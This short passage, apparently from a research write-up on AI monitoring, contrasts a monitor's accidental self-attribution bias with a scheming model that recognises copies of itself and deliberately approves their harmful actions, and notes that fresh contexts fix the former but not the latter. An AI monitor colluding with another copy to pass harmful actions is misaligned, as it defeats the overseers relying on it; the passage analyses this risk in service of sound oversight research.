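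A ratio based on unintentional mistakes also can't predict what a monitor would do if it approved harmful actions on purpose. Researchers worry that a scheming model might recognize another copy of itself and let its actions through. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias looks much the same from the outside, so lenient ratings are weak evidence of scheming, and ruling out scheming doesn't rule out lenient ratings. Starting a fresh conversation largely removed the accidental leniency in the code tests, but it wouldn't remove a hidden aim, because the model would still have the same weights. A developer worried about deliberate approval would need a monitor with different weights and some reason to believe that its training hadn't produced the same aim.
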